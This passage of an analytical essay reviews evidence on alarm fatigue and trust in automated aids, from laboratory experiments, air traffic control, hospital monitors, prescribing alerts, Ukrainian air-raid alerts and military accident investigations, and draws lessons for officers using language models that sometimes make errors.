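A flawless sequence scored about 95 on average. The score fell to 66 if the AI missed someone who was hard to see, and to 54 if it missed someone in plain view. Missing a person in plain view therefore lowered the score by a further 12 points, less than half of the roughly 29 points lost for missing someone who was hard to see.

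In the second experiment, participants scored the AI lower for misses (65) than for false alarms (79). The gauge experiment would suggest the opposite, but the result agrees with common sense about trains, since a false alarm means a few minutes of braking and a miss can kill. Position mattered most. The score fell to 38 when the AI missed a person on the tracks right in front of the train, but was 80 when it missed someone far away and clear of the tracks. Participants marked the AI down when the danger was greater, although the instructions had told them that it could only detect people and could not judge risk. For people and objects off the tracks, misses scored lower than false alarms close to the train, but the ratings did not differ at greater distances.

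So people don't always see false alarms as the worse error. Müller suggests that the results differ from earlier work because every error in these images was easy to see, whereas most earlier studies used difficult detection tasks, and because false alarms may seem less dangerous on a railway. Madhavan and colleagues had also found that misses and false alarms damaged trust to a similar degree when they were easy to see.

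Participants rated a sequence with misses at 65 as a whole, although their ratings of its ten images averaged 76, so a few bad images lowered the overall rating disproportionately. Further errors had less effect. In the third experiment, adding a false alarm to a sequence that already contained a miss lowered the score by only about 6 points, compared with about 16 for a false alarm alone in the second experiment. A reader who judges a brief in the same way would mark it down heavily for the first invented citation and much less for the next. But the participants gave these ratings without using the AI to do a task, and Müller cites work in which a detector's errors lowered people's performance without lowering their trust.

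### Students, small stakes and an alarm every half minute

The group with the false-alarm-prone gauge aid heard an alert about every 33 seconds (72 in 40 minutes). With the low threshold, the student pilots got one about every 14 seconds. An operator in the field may wait days for an alert and months for a true one. Wickens and Colcombe acknowledge that their rate of conflicts was higher than it would be even in very busy airspace. Frequent events help people learn how good an alarm is, and in the gauge experiment the screen also flashed green or red after every trial to show whether the student had been right. People who get few alerts, and no feedback on the ones they ignore, could misjudge an alarm for much longer.

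Even under these favorable conditions, people can be slow to revise their opinion of an aid. Schuler describes two studies by Hutchinson and colleagues in which participants identified vessels with the help of an aid. In the first, participants' use of the aid rose slowly when its reliability improved from 55% to 95%, and fell by more when its reliability declined from 95% to 55%. In the second, participants underused the aid at first and adjusted slowly. Neither study shows whether a staff that gave up on a poor model would return to a better one months later.

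A session of one to three hours is also too short to show how people habituate to alarms over months of shifts, so these experiments provide very little evidence about that cause of alarm fatigue.

The experiments' low stakes and frequent events probably bias the results in opposite directions. Dixon and colleagues paid $9 an hour plus bonuses, and a student who missed a failure lost at most a little money. Getty and colleagues' participants adapted closely to their payoffs, so people should answer more alarms when lives depend on it. But alarms outside the laboratory are true much less often than those in the experiments, which should make people answer fewer, and nobody can determine the net effect from laboratory results.

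Most participants were students, and even the pilots were still in training. Experienced operators may know which alarms tend to be false and under what conditions. Müller expects railway experts would have judged the AI quite differently from laypeople, possibly giving even more weight to danger, but doubts that expertise would make them free of bias.

The most serious gap in the evidence on disuse is that participants in the gauge and traffic experiments could not turn off the aid during a session. The experimenters recorded how participants responded to each alert, but an officer can stop opening the program. The nearest laboratory equivalent is a participant who ignores every alarm. At most about a tenth of the students in Bliss and colleagues' experiments did this, but it was much more common in Manzey and colleagues' chemical plant experiment when fewer than 40% of the alarms were true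 and participants could not check them.

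## Response records from air traffic control, hospitals and air-raid alerts

People who work with alarms every day face higher stakes than laboratory participants, and many hear the same alarm for years. Radar data, hospital video and mobile phone movements record how they respond. Their responses clearly weaken in some of these records and not at all in others, and the difference seems to depend partly on how much people can see for themselves.

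### Air traffic controllers

Air traffic control radar software projects each aircraft's path a short way ahead. It gives a conflict alert when two aircraft are about to come closer together than the rules allow, and the controller has to evaluate the alert without delay. In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) looked for a cry-wolf effect at five en-route centers, which handle aircraft between airports, and found none.

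Researchers examined the radar tracks around 497 air traffic control conflict alerts. For each alert, they determined whether it was true, whether an aircraft then changed its path and how long that took, and whether the two aircraft lost their required separation. About 47% of the alerts were false. Centers with more false alerts had no more missed or late responses to true ones and no more losses of separation, which suggests that false alerts had not taught controllers to ignore the system. Controllers often acted before the alert came.

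This is good evidence against a general cry-wolf effect among professionals, but a comparison of only five centers could easily miss a modest effect. More than half of the alerts were also true, and Wickens and Colcombe had expected false alarms to do more harm when fewer than half are. Another limitation is that radar tracks show turns, climbs and descents but not what a controller tells a pilot over the radio.

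Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai (2007) also used voice recordings in *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*. The US Federal Aviation Administration had requested the study after several incidents in which controllers seemed not to have responded properly to alerts. The recordings covered 607 conflict alerts at en-route centers and at terminal facilities, which handle traffic near airports. Controllers made no response to 62% of the en-route alerts and 44% of the terminal ones. Of the aircraft that did get a response, about 91% received an advisory about the other aircraft, but only about a third received an instruction to change course, altitude or speed.

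Neglect probably explains few of the cases in which controllers did not respond. Of the aircraft that got a response, 67% got it before the alert. In the en-route centers, 31% of alerts lasted 12 seconds or less, too short for a response to take effect, and 52% of the aircraft involved had a special status, such as military aircraft in reserved airspace or training flights whose maneuvers the controller already knew about. Allendoerfer and colleagues estimate that as many as 81% to 87% of conflict alerts gave controllers no useful information. For the en-route centers, they evidently added the 62% of alerts without a response to the roughly 25% (67% of the remaining 38%) where the controller had already acted. In a later paper, *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008), the same three researchers give only the lower figures of 62% and 44%,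 apparently because they counted only alerts without a response. By either count these were nuisance alerts rather than false alarms, since they were correct by the software's own rules.

None of the 1,573 conflict alerts in the wider sample led to an operational error, such as a loss of the required separation. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because zero in 1,573 is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about one in 500. Allendoerfer and colleagues still warn that so many nuisance alerts may desensitize controllers. They base this warning on research in other fields and acknowledge that their own data don't show how the alerts affected performance.

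They also apply the rule that an aid less than 70% reliable is worse than none, and conclude that the alerts would have to improve dramatically. But that rule is about reliability over all cases, including those where no alert sounds, and not about the share of alerts that are useful. Desensitization is still a concern at Washington's Reagan National Airport, where conflict alerts are common, according to the US accident investigation board (NTSB, 2026).

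### Independent sight of the traffic

A controller watches the same aircraft as the software, talks to the pilots and knows roughly what each flight will do next. Meyer and Kuchar's analysis implies that someone with such good evidence loses little by distrusting an aid, which would explain how controllers keep aircraft apart despite so many pointless alerts. The absence of a cry-wolf effect is therefore only limited evidence that controllers heed the alerts, because those who act on what they see on the radar will deal with a true conflict in time even if they pay the alert very little attention.

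Controllers can also learn why particular alerts are wrong. In one of Allendoerfer and colleagues' recordings, a pilot asks why flying an approach exactly as published sets off low-altitude alerts. The controller replies that the software has the wrong altitudes for that area, that the rules still require controllers to pass the alert on, and that the error may never be fixed. Someone who knows this can discount that alert and still take an alert near a mountain seriously.

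Diack, Blundell and Li (2024) report an extreme case from the upper airspace of West Africa in *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness*. Three controllers reviewed all 315 short-term conflict alerts from January to November 2023. Only two were true, so 99.4% were false (the paper gives 99.99%, an arithmetical error). In 229 of the alerts there was only one aircraft. The system received its position from both radar and the aircraft's own transmitter, failed to match the two, and gave an alert as if they were two aircraft about to collide. Another 29 alerts involved no aircraft.

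Diack and colleagues also surveyed 26 controllers. Nineteen said they analyzed each alert before acknowledging it, and seven said they inhibited the alerts because there were so many. No incident resulted. Diack and colleagues suggest that the controllers anticipated conflicts, perhaps with the help of other, more accurate alerts in the system.

Only two of the 315 alerts were true, so checking them all is worthwhile only if catching a true conflict is worth more than about 157 needless checks. It easily is, because a check takes only a glance at a radar screen and a collision is so harmful. The seven controllers were therefore probably wrong to inhibit the alerts, unless their other tools would have caught the same conflicts. Two true alerts are far too few to measure whether anyone responded to them more slowly.

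None of these studies varied how much the controllers could see, so the protective effect is inferred from their habit of acting first. If the inference is right, an officer who knows a river well can safely use a language model that sometimes gets the river's width wrong, because the officer will notice and correct the figure. That keeps the error out of the brief, but the officer may still trust the model less, since people in laboratory experiments distrusted an aid more when its errors looked easy to avoid. An officer who has never seen the river has to rely on the model or look the width up.

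### Nurses and bedside monitors

A nurse outside a patient's room has much less information than a controller in front of a radar screen, and hospital monitors also give far more alarms. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) covers every alarm from 77 intensive-care beds at the University of California, San Francisco, in March 2013. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients. About 85% were silent messages on a screen, and the other 381,560 were audible, or 187 per bed per day.

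Four nurse scientists then checked 12,671 alarms for six kinds of abnormal heart rhythm against the stored heart tracings and blood pressure readings, and found that 88.8% were false. Even true alarms often required no action. Of 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that can be fatal, 93% were for episodes too short to need treatment.

The overall rate combines types of alarm that differ greatly in accuracy. *An algorithm strategy for precise patient monitoring in a connected healthcare enterprise*, by a colleague of Drew's, reports accuracies for the same six alarms from 3.3% for ventricular bradycardia, a slow heart rhythm, to 68.7% for ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart stops pumping. A nurse who runs to the fibrillation alarm but finishes a task before answering the bradycardia alarm is using this information well, yet would seem to ignore most alarms in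 a count of all responses.

Drew and colleagues counted alarms but did not record how nurses responded. For *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* (2015), Bonafide, Lin and colleagues filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital in Philadelphia for 210 hours. They called an alarm actionable if it was valid and led, or should have led, to treatment or a consultation. Of the alarms about patients' conditions, 87% in intensive care and 99% on an ordinary ward were not actionable.

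They then measured how long the nurse took to come in or look through the window when a potentially critical alarm sounded with no clinician in the room. The table groups these alarms by how many non-actionable alarms the same patient had produced in the previous two hours.

| Earlier non-actionable alarms | Intensive care: half answered within | Intensive care: 95% answered within | Ward: half answered within | Ward: 95% answered within |
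|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 min | 25.1 min | 9.8 min | 28.9 min |
| 30–79 | 6.3 min | 26.0 min | 11.6 min | 63.2 min |
| 80 or more | 16.0 min | 33.1 min | 8.3 min | 69.5 min |

The typical delay grew tenfold in intensive care. On the ward it hardly changed and was shortest after the most alarms, but the slowest responses went from about half an hour to more than an hour. The bottom row is the least certain because it covers only 27 alarms in intensive care and 58 on the ward.

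Alarm fatigue would be expected to produce this pattern, but other factors could also explain it. Bonafide and colleagues had too few nurses and patients to adjust for workload or for how ill each child was. A restless child whose sensor keeps slipping will set off many alarms, and a nurse who has just checked on that child has some reason to finish with another patient first. The nurses also had little help in telling one alarm from another, because the message on their phones gave only the room number and the word "monitor".

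A larger study from the same hospital suggests that nurses still choose fairly well which alarms to answer quickly. For *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms*, Bonafide, Localio, Holmes and their co-workers (2017) filmed 38 nurses caring for 100 children. According to HealthDay's *Chronic Alarm Fatigue Key Determinant of Response Time* (2017), 50 of the 11,745 alarms were critical, and nurses responded to those in about a minute on average. The median response time for all alarms was 10.4 minutes. Nurses were slower at the end of the working day.

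In an interview quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *Alarm fatigue*, Bonafide said the nurses were "doing a great job predicting which alarms were going to be important". The nursing researchers Sowan and Reed called the overall delays "astonishing" for a leading children's hospital. Both could be right, because 50 critical alarms are too few to show how often a nurse's prediction fails badly.

Nurses can also value alarms and still leave most of them unanswered. In *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms*, Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues (2017) recorded nearly 6,000 critical alarms from ten premature babies in a Dutch hospital with private rooms. When no nurse was in the room, one came within 90 seconds for only 26% of the alarms. Yet most of the 56 nurses who filled in a questionnaire considered the critical alarms clinically relevant.

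The nurses looked at their handheld devices and considered what they knew about the baby before deciding whether to go. They were more likely to go for a slow heartbeat than for low oxygen, and when the alarm lasted. Waiting a moment was often sensible, since half of the low-oxygen alarms ended within about 10 seconds. Alarms were also short in a Kenyan newborn unit, where 87% of 565,413 alarms lasted 30 seconds or less, according to *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* (2026).

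Staff can respond to alarms differently from how they describe them. For *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025) collected data on 396,011 alarms from three Swedish emergency departments over two months and interviewed 20 of the staff. One nurse compared the alarms to "the boy who cried wolf" and said that people come to assume an alarm is nothing. But the median time to confirm a severe alarm was 11 seconds, and the researchers estimated that an extra 250 alarms an hour would add only about 2 seconds. The same increase would add about 52 seconds to the median for less severe alarms, which normally took 132 seconds. The researchers could not measure how many alarms were false, and confirming an alarm at the bedside takes less thought than examining the patient. Still, staff seem to have kept responding quickly to the most severe alarms even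 when there were more alarms overall.

### Prescribing alerts, which carry advice

When a doctor orders a drug electronically, the software can compare the order with the patient's allergies and other medicines and advise against it. The doctor accepts or overrides the advice. Prescribing alerts are the closest medical precedent for a language model used by a military staff, because they make a recommendation and leave the decision to a professional. But they interrupt the doctor, which a chatbot normally doesn't do.

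Clinicians override most of the alerts their software gives them. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier research that found override rates of 49% to 96%. The paper's own study covered 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at a network of New York health centers from January 2010 to June 2013. They received 326,203 drug alerts and almost 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations and cancer screening. The typical clinician accepted about 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts.

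Ancker and colleagues tested two explanations for alert fatigue. If the cause was overload, clinicians would accept fewer alerts when they had more work, more complicated patients or more uninformative alerts to sort through. If it was habituation, which the paper calls desensitization, clinicians would accept a new alert often at first and less often over time.

For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were about 30% less likely to accept any one of them, so an acceptance rate of 20% would fall to 14%. The number of patients and visits made no difference to acceptance. Clinicians were also 10% less likely to accept a reminder for each rise of five percentage points in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year. Ancker and colleagues treat repeats as a rough equivalent of false alarms, because they seldom contain anything new.

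Ancker and colleagues found no general habituation. Of six newly introduced reminders, only the one for flu vaccination in patients over 65 had an early peak followed by a decline, and many of those patients had probably been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season. Six reminders is a small sample, however, and Ancker and colleagues cite a study by Embi and Leonard (2012) in which doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks.

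A clinician who had overridden a reminder had an 88% chance of overriding it the next time for the same patient, compared with 52% if the clinician had accepted it the first time. For drug alerts, the figures were 99.9% and 58%. This could be a habit of dismissal, or it could be consistent judgment, since a good reason to override an alert often still applies months later.

The main associations also compare different clinicians' averages. Clinicians who get more reminders accept a smaller share of them, but this does not show that an individual clinician becomes less willing to accept reminders as they accumulate. Evidence from nurses in British hospitals has a similar weakness. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) describes work by Slight and colleagues, in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported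 less vigilance and overrode more alerts than nurses who received fewer than 10. The data were self-reported at a single point in time.

Many overrides are justified, because the doctor knows something that the software doesn't. For example, a patient may have taken two drugs together for years without harm, but the alert will still appear at every renewal. Other overrides have led to medication errors, serious injury and death. Ancker and colleagues had no information on how dangerous each drug combination was and did not review individual cases. Their data therefore can't separate the justified overrides from the harmful ones, and an override rate of 96% doesn't show how often doctors should have accepted the advice.

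Miller and colleagues (2011) had experts judge which overrides of alerts about the blood thinner warfarin were inappropriate. The only factor associated with an inappropriate override was the number of non-critical alerts that arrived at the same time. This is more worrying than a high override rate because it connects useless advice with the rejection of useful advice. The equivalent for a language model would be an officer striking out a correct warning about a bridge because it came in a list with five trivial ones.

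Professional knowledge seems to affect acceptance too. Nurse practitioners were over four times as likely as doctors to accept drug alerts, although both groups accepted fewer than 1%. Ancker and colleagues suggest that nurse practitioners may follow guidelines more closely, or may accept more advice about drugs because they have had less training in pharmacology. If the second explanation is right, expertise makes people more likely to reject advice, but acceptance rates can't show whether it also makes them better at choosing which advice to reject.

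Some clinicians have stopped relying on alerts altogether. A hospital clinician quoted in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) said that the alerts in the electronic record were not effective, "so we don't rely on those alerts, so there's no fatigue involved". A survey that asked only about fatigue would have recorded this person as having no problem. Yet disregarding alerts in this way is closer to what people fear officers will do with language models than clicking "override" in annoyance is.

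### Air-raid alerts in Ukraine

Ukraine warns civilians of air raids through sirens and a phone app, and taking shelter means giving up sleep or work. *Civil Response to Government Alerts Declines During Russian Invasion of Ukraine*, a working paper that preceded a 2023 article in *PNAS*, tracked people's phones to measure how they responded to the alerts. The data covered more than 3,000 alerts and 17 million devices, about 60% of the connected population, according to the University of Michigan's *Researchers find lifesaving impact of early warning systems in Ukraine* (2023).

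The researchers looked for a sudden change in movement as each alert went out. Little else is likely to change across a whole region at that exact minute, so a jump in movement was probably caused by the alert. They found that people responded sharply, quickly seeking shelter, but that the response weakened over time. In the Voice of America report *'Alert Fatigue' Is Costing Ukrainians Their Lives*, Ulianovska (2023) dates the decline to about three or four months into the war.

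Minute-by-minute timing is strong evidence that people move in response to alerts, but much weaker evidence about why they responded less by the summer, because much else had changed in those months. Phone location data is also an imperfect measure of sheltering. Reuters' *After narrow escape, air raid sirens spark panic for a Kyiv child* (2026) describes some residents who go to a shelter, others who take precautions at home and others who ignore the siren. A phone's location may not distinguish someone who has moved into the hallway from someone who has stayed in bed.

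The decline doesn't necessarily mean that people had come to think the alerts were false. Alerts covered whole regions, so one could be correct even if nothing exploded near most of the people who heard it. They were also frequent. Kyiv Independent's *Why some in Ukraine don't seek shelter during air raid alerts* reports more than 40,000 sirens in a little over two years, or about 50 a day across the country.

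People who believe the danger is unchanged may still stop going to the shelter, because broken sleep becomes harder to bear after many nights of alerts. This greater burden can justify staying in bed, just as a lower chance of a real threat can. It is therefore hard to tell from an air-raid record whether people stopped responding because they trusted the alerts less or because they were exhausted.

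Nearby attacks seem to restore people's response to sirens, at least for a time. Bigg and Arraf reported in *The New York Times* in July 2022 that sirens had become background noise to some Ukrainians, and that a series of deadly missile strikes then changed how people weighed the risk. In June 2026, after more than four years of war, Reuters described a six-year-old girl in Kyiv who began to panic at alerts only after a blast hit her family's apartment. These are individual stories, but they fit the idea in Sawada and colleagues' flood model that a true alarm can rebuild trust. They also suggest that people who had seemed indifferent to the siren still knew what it meant.

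### What the records can show about cause

Operational records are good evidence of how many alarms people get and how often they respond. They are much less informative about responses to true alerts, which are scarce. Only 2 of the 315 alerts in West Africa were true, and only 50 of the 11,745 in Philadelphia were critical. Wickens and colleagues had roughly 260 true alerts, which is one reason to take their negative result seriously. When nearly every alarm is pointless, a slow average response may mean only that staff have learned to recognize the pointless ones.

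The causes of delay also tend to occur together. A busy ward has more alarms, sicker patients and fewer free nurses, each of which can slow a response. In *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework* (2026), nurses said that when they were short of staff they answered alarms from emergency patients first, which is a response to overload, not distrust. Separating the two would require changing how often alarms are false while keeping everything else the same, for example by randomly assigning different alarm settings to similar wards. None of the response studies here did this. Ancker and colleagues came closest to separating the causes with observational data, by testing for patterns that overload and habituation should not share.

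Most of these people were not free to abandon the system either. A controller has to evaluate every conflict alert, and the nurses in Philadelphia needed a doctor's order to change a monitor's limits, so their records could show slow and perfunctory responses but seldom outright disuse. Where staff did have a choice, some deliberately disabled or avoided alarms because earlier experience had worn them out, according to *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026), a review of devices that follow patients' vital signs. The review found mostly negative effects of alerts in 30 of 48 studies.

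## Accident and combat investigations

Operational records contain few important true alarms, but many accident investigations begin with one. Investigators question survivors, recover recordings and work out who could have known of the danger and when. Their reports are therefore a good place to look for cases in which military professionals dismissed a real attack because of earlier false alarms. At least one such case exists, although false alarms were only part of what went wrong.

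### HMS Sheffield

On 4 May 1982, during the Falklands War, two Argentine Super Étendard jets flew low toward a British naval force and fired two Exocet anti-ship missiles. One hit the destroyer HMS Sheffield. Twenty of the crew died and 26 were injured, according to a minister's answer in Hansard (2001), the record of the British Parliament.

One of the force's two warnings came about 13 minutes before the impact, when the aircraft carrier HMS Invincible detected a radar contact some 180 miles away that was consistent with the Argentine jets. After many spurious contacts over the previous few days, the carrier's staff judged this one spurious too. In a written answer in Hansard (2000), the defense minister John Spellar added that nothing else pointed to an attack at that moment.

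The second warning came about six minutes before the impact, when another destroyer, HMS Glasgow, picked up transmissions from the jets' radar and alerted the other ships. Spellar estimates that this gave Sheffield five minutes' warning. The force had already lost about seven minutes by dismissing the first contact.

Sheffield also failed to use those five minutes for reasons unrelated to false alarms. The ship had a receiver that could detect aircraft radar, but the crew was using a satellite transmitter that interfered with it, as another minister explained in Hansard (1986). The air-defense officer, Nick Batho, was away from the operations room. STRASAM's *The Attack on HMS Sheffield in the Falklands War* retells his statement that he had gone to the bridge to check the height of the clouds. He expected bombs, which pilots could aim only if they could see the ship, because British intelligence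 believed that Argentina had not managed to fit Exocets to its jets. He later called leaving the operations room a serious error of judgment.

But the false alarms also affected the response to the second warning. The 1986 answer gives them, along with unfamiliar Argentine tactics, as a reason for the doubt about Glasgow's contacts. Batho recalled many reports of the Super Étendard's radar over the preceding days. Each time the aircraft turned out to be a friendly Sea Harrier, and the crew grew skeptical. *The Falklands War Part 9* (2018), a post on the naval history blog Naval Gazing, attributes the false alarms to the similar radar of another Argentine fighter, the Mirage III, and to atmospheric conditions that produced realistic false tracks. By its account, the air-warfare controller on Invincible dismissed Glasgow's report as another false contact.

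According to the blog, which draws on the official history of the war, the controller wanted a second contact to confirm the report. Sheffield was the obvious ship to provide one, but its receiver was blocked. It would have reported nothing whether or not the jets were there, so the lack of a report from Sheffield was not evidence against Glasgow's warning. An officer could make a similar mistake by deciding that a manual cited by a language model doesn't exist because he can't find it while the library's network is down.

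Glasgow's crew had been through the same days of false alarms but still went to action stations and fired chaff, which creates false radar targets to draw missiles away. The destroyer HMS Coventry also detected signs of the attack and fired chaff, according to HMS Coventry D118's *Our War*, a history of the ship. A run of false alarms was evidently not enough by itself to make a crew ignore a real one. Both ships had picked up the signals on their own receivers, while Sheffield at first had only another ship's report of them.

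Whether the Sheffield crew's skepticism was reasonable depends on what they would have lost by responding. The ship had 48 chaff rockets and needed 16 for each defensive pattern, so three false alarms would have used up the supply. But the crew could have switched off the satellite transmitter and listened for a minute, losing almost nothing. If catching a real attack is worth 999 times as much as a minute of transmission, listening is worthwhile even when only one report in 1,000 is true. The crew eventually switched the transmitter off, in time to detect the incoming missile's homing radar.

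Batho's account needs some caution. Batho gave it 24 years after the attack, following long public criticism, and false alarms are a more forgivable explanation than an absent officer. MercoPress' *Findings into the loss of HMS Sheffield become public* (2006) reported that the Ministry of Defence redacted the board of inquiry's published findings and withheld the witness statements, so outsiders can't compare the account with what the crew said in 1982. However, the ministers' answers support the central point, and Spellar explicitly said why Invincible's staff dismissed the first contact.

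### USS Stark

Five years later, Exocets hit another unprepared warship, whose crew had become complacent for a different reason. On the evening of 17 May 1987, an Iraqi Mirage fired two of the missiles at the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors. The timeline below comes from the formal investigation, which the Department of the Navy (2018) released in redacted form. Two of the distances come from an account by the U.S. Naval Institute, a professional association.

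| Time | Distance of the jet (nautical miles) | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 20:58 | 70 | Stark's radar detects the jet |
| 21:03 | 43 | A radar operator asks to radio a warning, and the officer in charge says "No, wait" |
| 21:05 | 32.5 | The jet turns toward the ship, and nobody on watch notices |
| 21:07 | 22.5 | The jet fires its first missile, and the officer notices the turn and sends for the captain |
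| 21:08 | about 12 | The operator radios two warnings, and the jet fires its second missile |
| 21:09 | about 10 | Both missiles hit |

The watch had assumed that the jet would pass harmlessly, no closer than 11 miles away, and prepared to collect data for a report they would have to file afterward. At 21:02 the radar operator told the officer in charge that the jet would come within four miles, but a minute later the officer was still holding back the radio warning. Investigators found that this officer gave "little or no credence" to the possibility of an attack, although a briefing in February had called indiscriminate attack a significant danger.

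The watch had become used to real attack flights that had always been harmless to them, which are closer to nuisance alarms than to false alarms. An American radar aircraft and another ship had tracked the jet correctly and reported that it was flying an attack profile, so a more accurate radar would not have helped. According to the Naval Institute, Iraq had flown 330 such missions in nine months and hit 40 ships, but had never attacked an American warship. Iraqi aircraft flew over American ships every day.

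Their experience was also weaker evidence of safety than it must have seemed. Zero attacks in 330 missions is statistically compatible with an attack rate of up to about one in 110, and many of those missions probably came nowhere near an American ship. A radio call would have been worth making even if the risk had been much lower. When the operator asked to make one, the jet was 43 miles away, still outside the Exocet's nominal range of 38 miles. The House Armed Services Committee concluded, in a passage quoted by Time, that nothing Stark did could have ruled out a hit, but that the crew had failed to take steps that could have made one less likely.

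Three days earlier, an Iraqi Mirage had approached the destroyer USS Coontz. When it was 39 miles away, the crew asked it to identify itself, turned the ship to bring the weapons to bear, loaded a missile onto the launcher and armed the chaff. So not every crew that was used to these flights had relaxed.

A false contact took up some of the watch's time. Around 21:00, and again at 21:04, another operator on Stark reported a surface vessel that would pass within about 1,000 yards. A check with a second radar later showed that the vessel didn't exist. The investigators did not say whether the false reports distracted anyone from the jet.

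Stark also had a silenced alarm. According to the Naval Institute, the main operator of the ship's electronic warning receiver had switched off the sound that signaled an incoming missile. The operator later said that it went off too easily and interfered with other signal analysis. This is a fairly pure example of alarm fatigue leading to disuse, but it rests on a single published account, and the legible parts of the Navy's findings don't mention it. Switching off the sound may also have made no difference. Neither of the two operators saw a missile warning on the screen, and the receiver's software may have been unable to recognize the missile, in which case the alarm would not have sounded anyway.

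### Disabled by an organization or disregarded by a crew

An organization can silence an alarm for everyone at once, and the people it was meant to protect may never find out. In August 1997, Korean Air Flight 801, a Boeing 747, descended too early on a rainy night approach to Guam and hit a hill, killing 228 of the 254 people on board. The island's air traffic control radar had software designed to warn the controller when an aircraft was dangerously low. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had disabled the warnings within 54 nautical miles of the radar because too many were nuisance alerts. The software's range was 55 nautical miles, so it worked only in the outermost mile.

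The National Transportation Safety Board attributed the crash mainly to the captain's poorly executed approach and the other crew members' failure to monitor it. The board listed the captain's fatigue, the airline's training and the inhibited warning as contributing factors. It calculated that the original software would have alerted the controller about a minute before impact, probably in time for a radio call to save the aircraft.

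The controller had no alert to ignore, so this was not a cry-wolf effect. Wickens and colleagues found that controllers have kept responding to true alerts despite many false ones, but they can't respond if the software gives no alert. In signal detection terms, the FAA had raised the threshold so far that it eliminated hits along with false alarms. An evaluation in 1995 had noted that the system was inhibited, but nobody corrected it.

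The crash of a Polish Air Force Tu-154 at Smolensk, Russia, on 10 April 2010 shows the other pattern, in which the warning sounded and the crew carried on. The aircraft was taking President Lech Kaczyński and a large delegation to a memorial ceremony. The crew descended through thick fog toward a military airfield with little landing equipment. The terrain warning system gave a warning of ground ahead, then repeated warnings to pull up. The crew began to climb too late, and the aircraft hit trees and crashed, killing all 96 people on board.

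The terrain warning system compared the aircraft's position with a database of terrain and airports, and Smolensk's military airfield was not in the database. The system would therefore have treated even a normal landing there as a flight into the ground. A crew that knew this had some reason to discount the warning as a false alarm. But they couldn't see the ground, so unlike a controller in front of a radar screen, they had no independent evidence that the warning was false. The Polish commission of inquiry listed the failure to respond to the "pull up" warning among the contributing factors, along with the crew's poor monitoring of their altitude, mistakes by the Russian controllers and inadequate training in the air force unit.

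Investigators can't tell from a cockpit recording whether a crew disbelieved a warning or was too busy to take it in. They can more easily establish whether the warning was disabled or disregarded. That distinction matters for language models because how much officers use a model doesn't reliably show how much they trust it. If a headquarters withdrew a model after complaints about hallucinations, use would fall to zero even if most officers still trusted it. Officers who had stopped believing a model could also keep opening it for months because a superior expected them to.

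### Dependence on a wrong system and rejection of a right one

Other investigations describe crews who relied too much on a system that was wrong. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March, a battery destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. The Patriot's software had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars. On 2 April, the system mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile, and Patriot missiles hit the aircraft and killed its pilot.

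A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later found that the Patriot operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained its crews to trust the software. This approach made sense against a mass missile attack, which would leave no time for discussion. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in that phase of the war, while Iraq launched only nine ballistic missiles at targets the batteries defended. If the software had mistaken one sortie in 10,000 for a missile and recognized all nine real missiles, about four of its 13 missile alerts, or nearly a third, would have been for friendly aircraft.

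The crews could hardly have learned this from experience, because most of them saw few alerts or none and had very little time to check one. This was misuse at a false-alarm rate that would have made a hospital monitor seem very reliable. It fits the idea that errors reduce trust only among people who notice them. An officer who has never looked up a language model's citations is similarly unlikely to have noticed its errors.

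On 3 July 1988, the year after the attack on Stark, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) uses the incident as an example of algorithm aversion. According to the paper, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected this output under extreme stress. Stark's crew had made the opposite kind of mistake with their target and, in a way, with their computer.

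The Navy's investigation supports a narrower version. The system's recorded data showed an aircraft climbing and sending a civilian identification code, but crew members reported a descending F-14 fighter. Some of them may have misread the altitude or linked another aircraft's identification signal to this one, rather than seen the correct data and disbelieved it. Either way, they had no history of false alarms that would have made them distrust Aegis. They were in a gun battle with Iranian boats and expected an attack from the air. The memory of the attack on Stark may also have made them quicker to fire, and commanders had modified the rules of engagement since then. People can therefore fail to use a correct system for reasons unrelated to its past errors.

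Operators are sometimes right to disbelieve an alarm. On 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's satellite warning system indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction to his superiors instead of an attack. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off clouds. Petrov later said he doubted the alert because a real attack would have involved far more than five missiles, ground radars had detected nothing, and the system was new and seemed unreliable.

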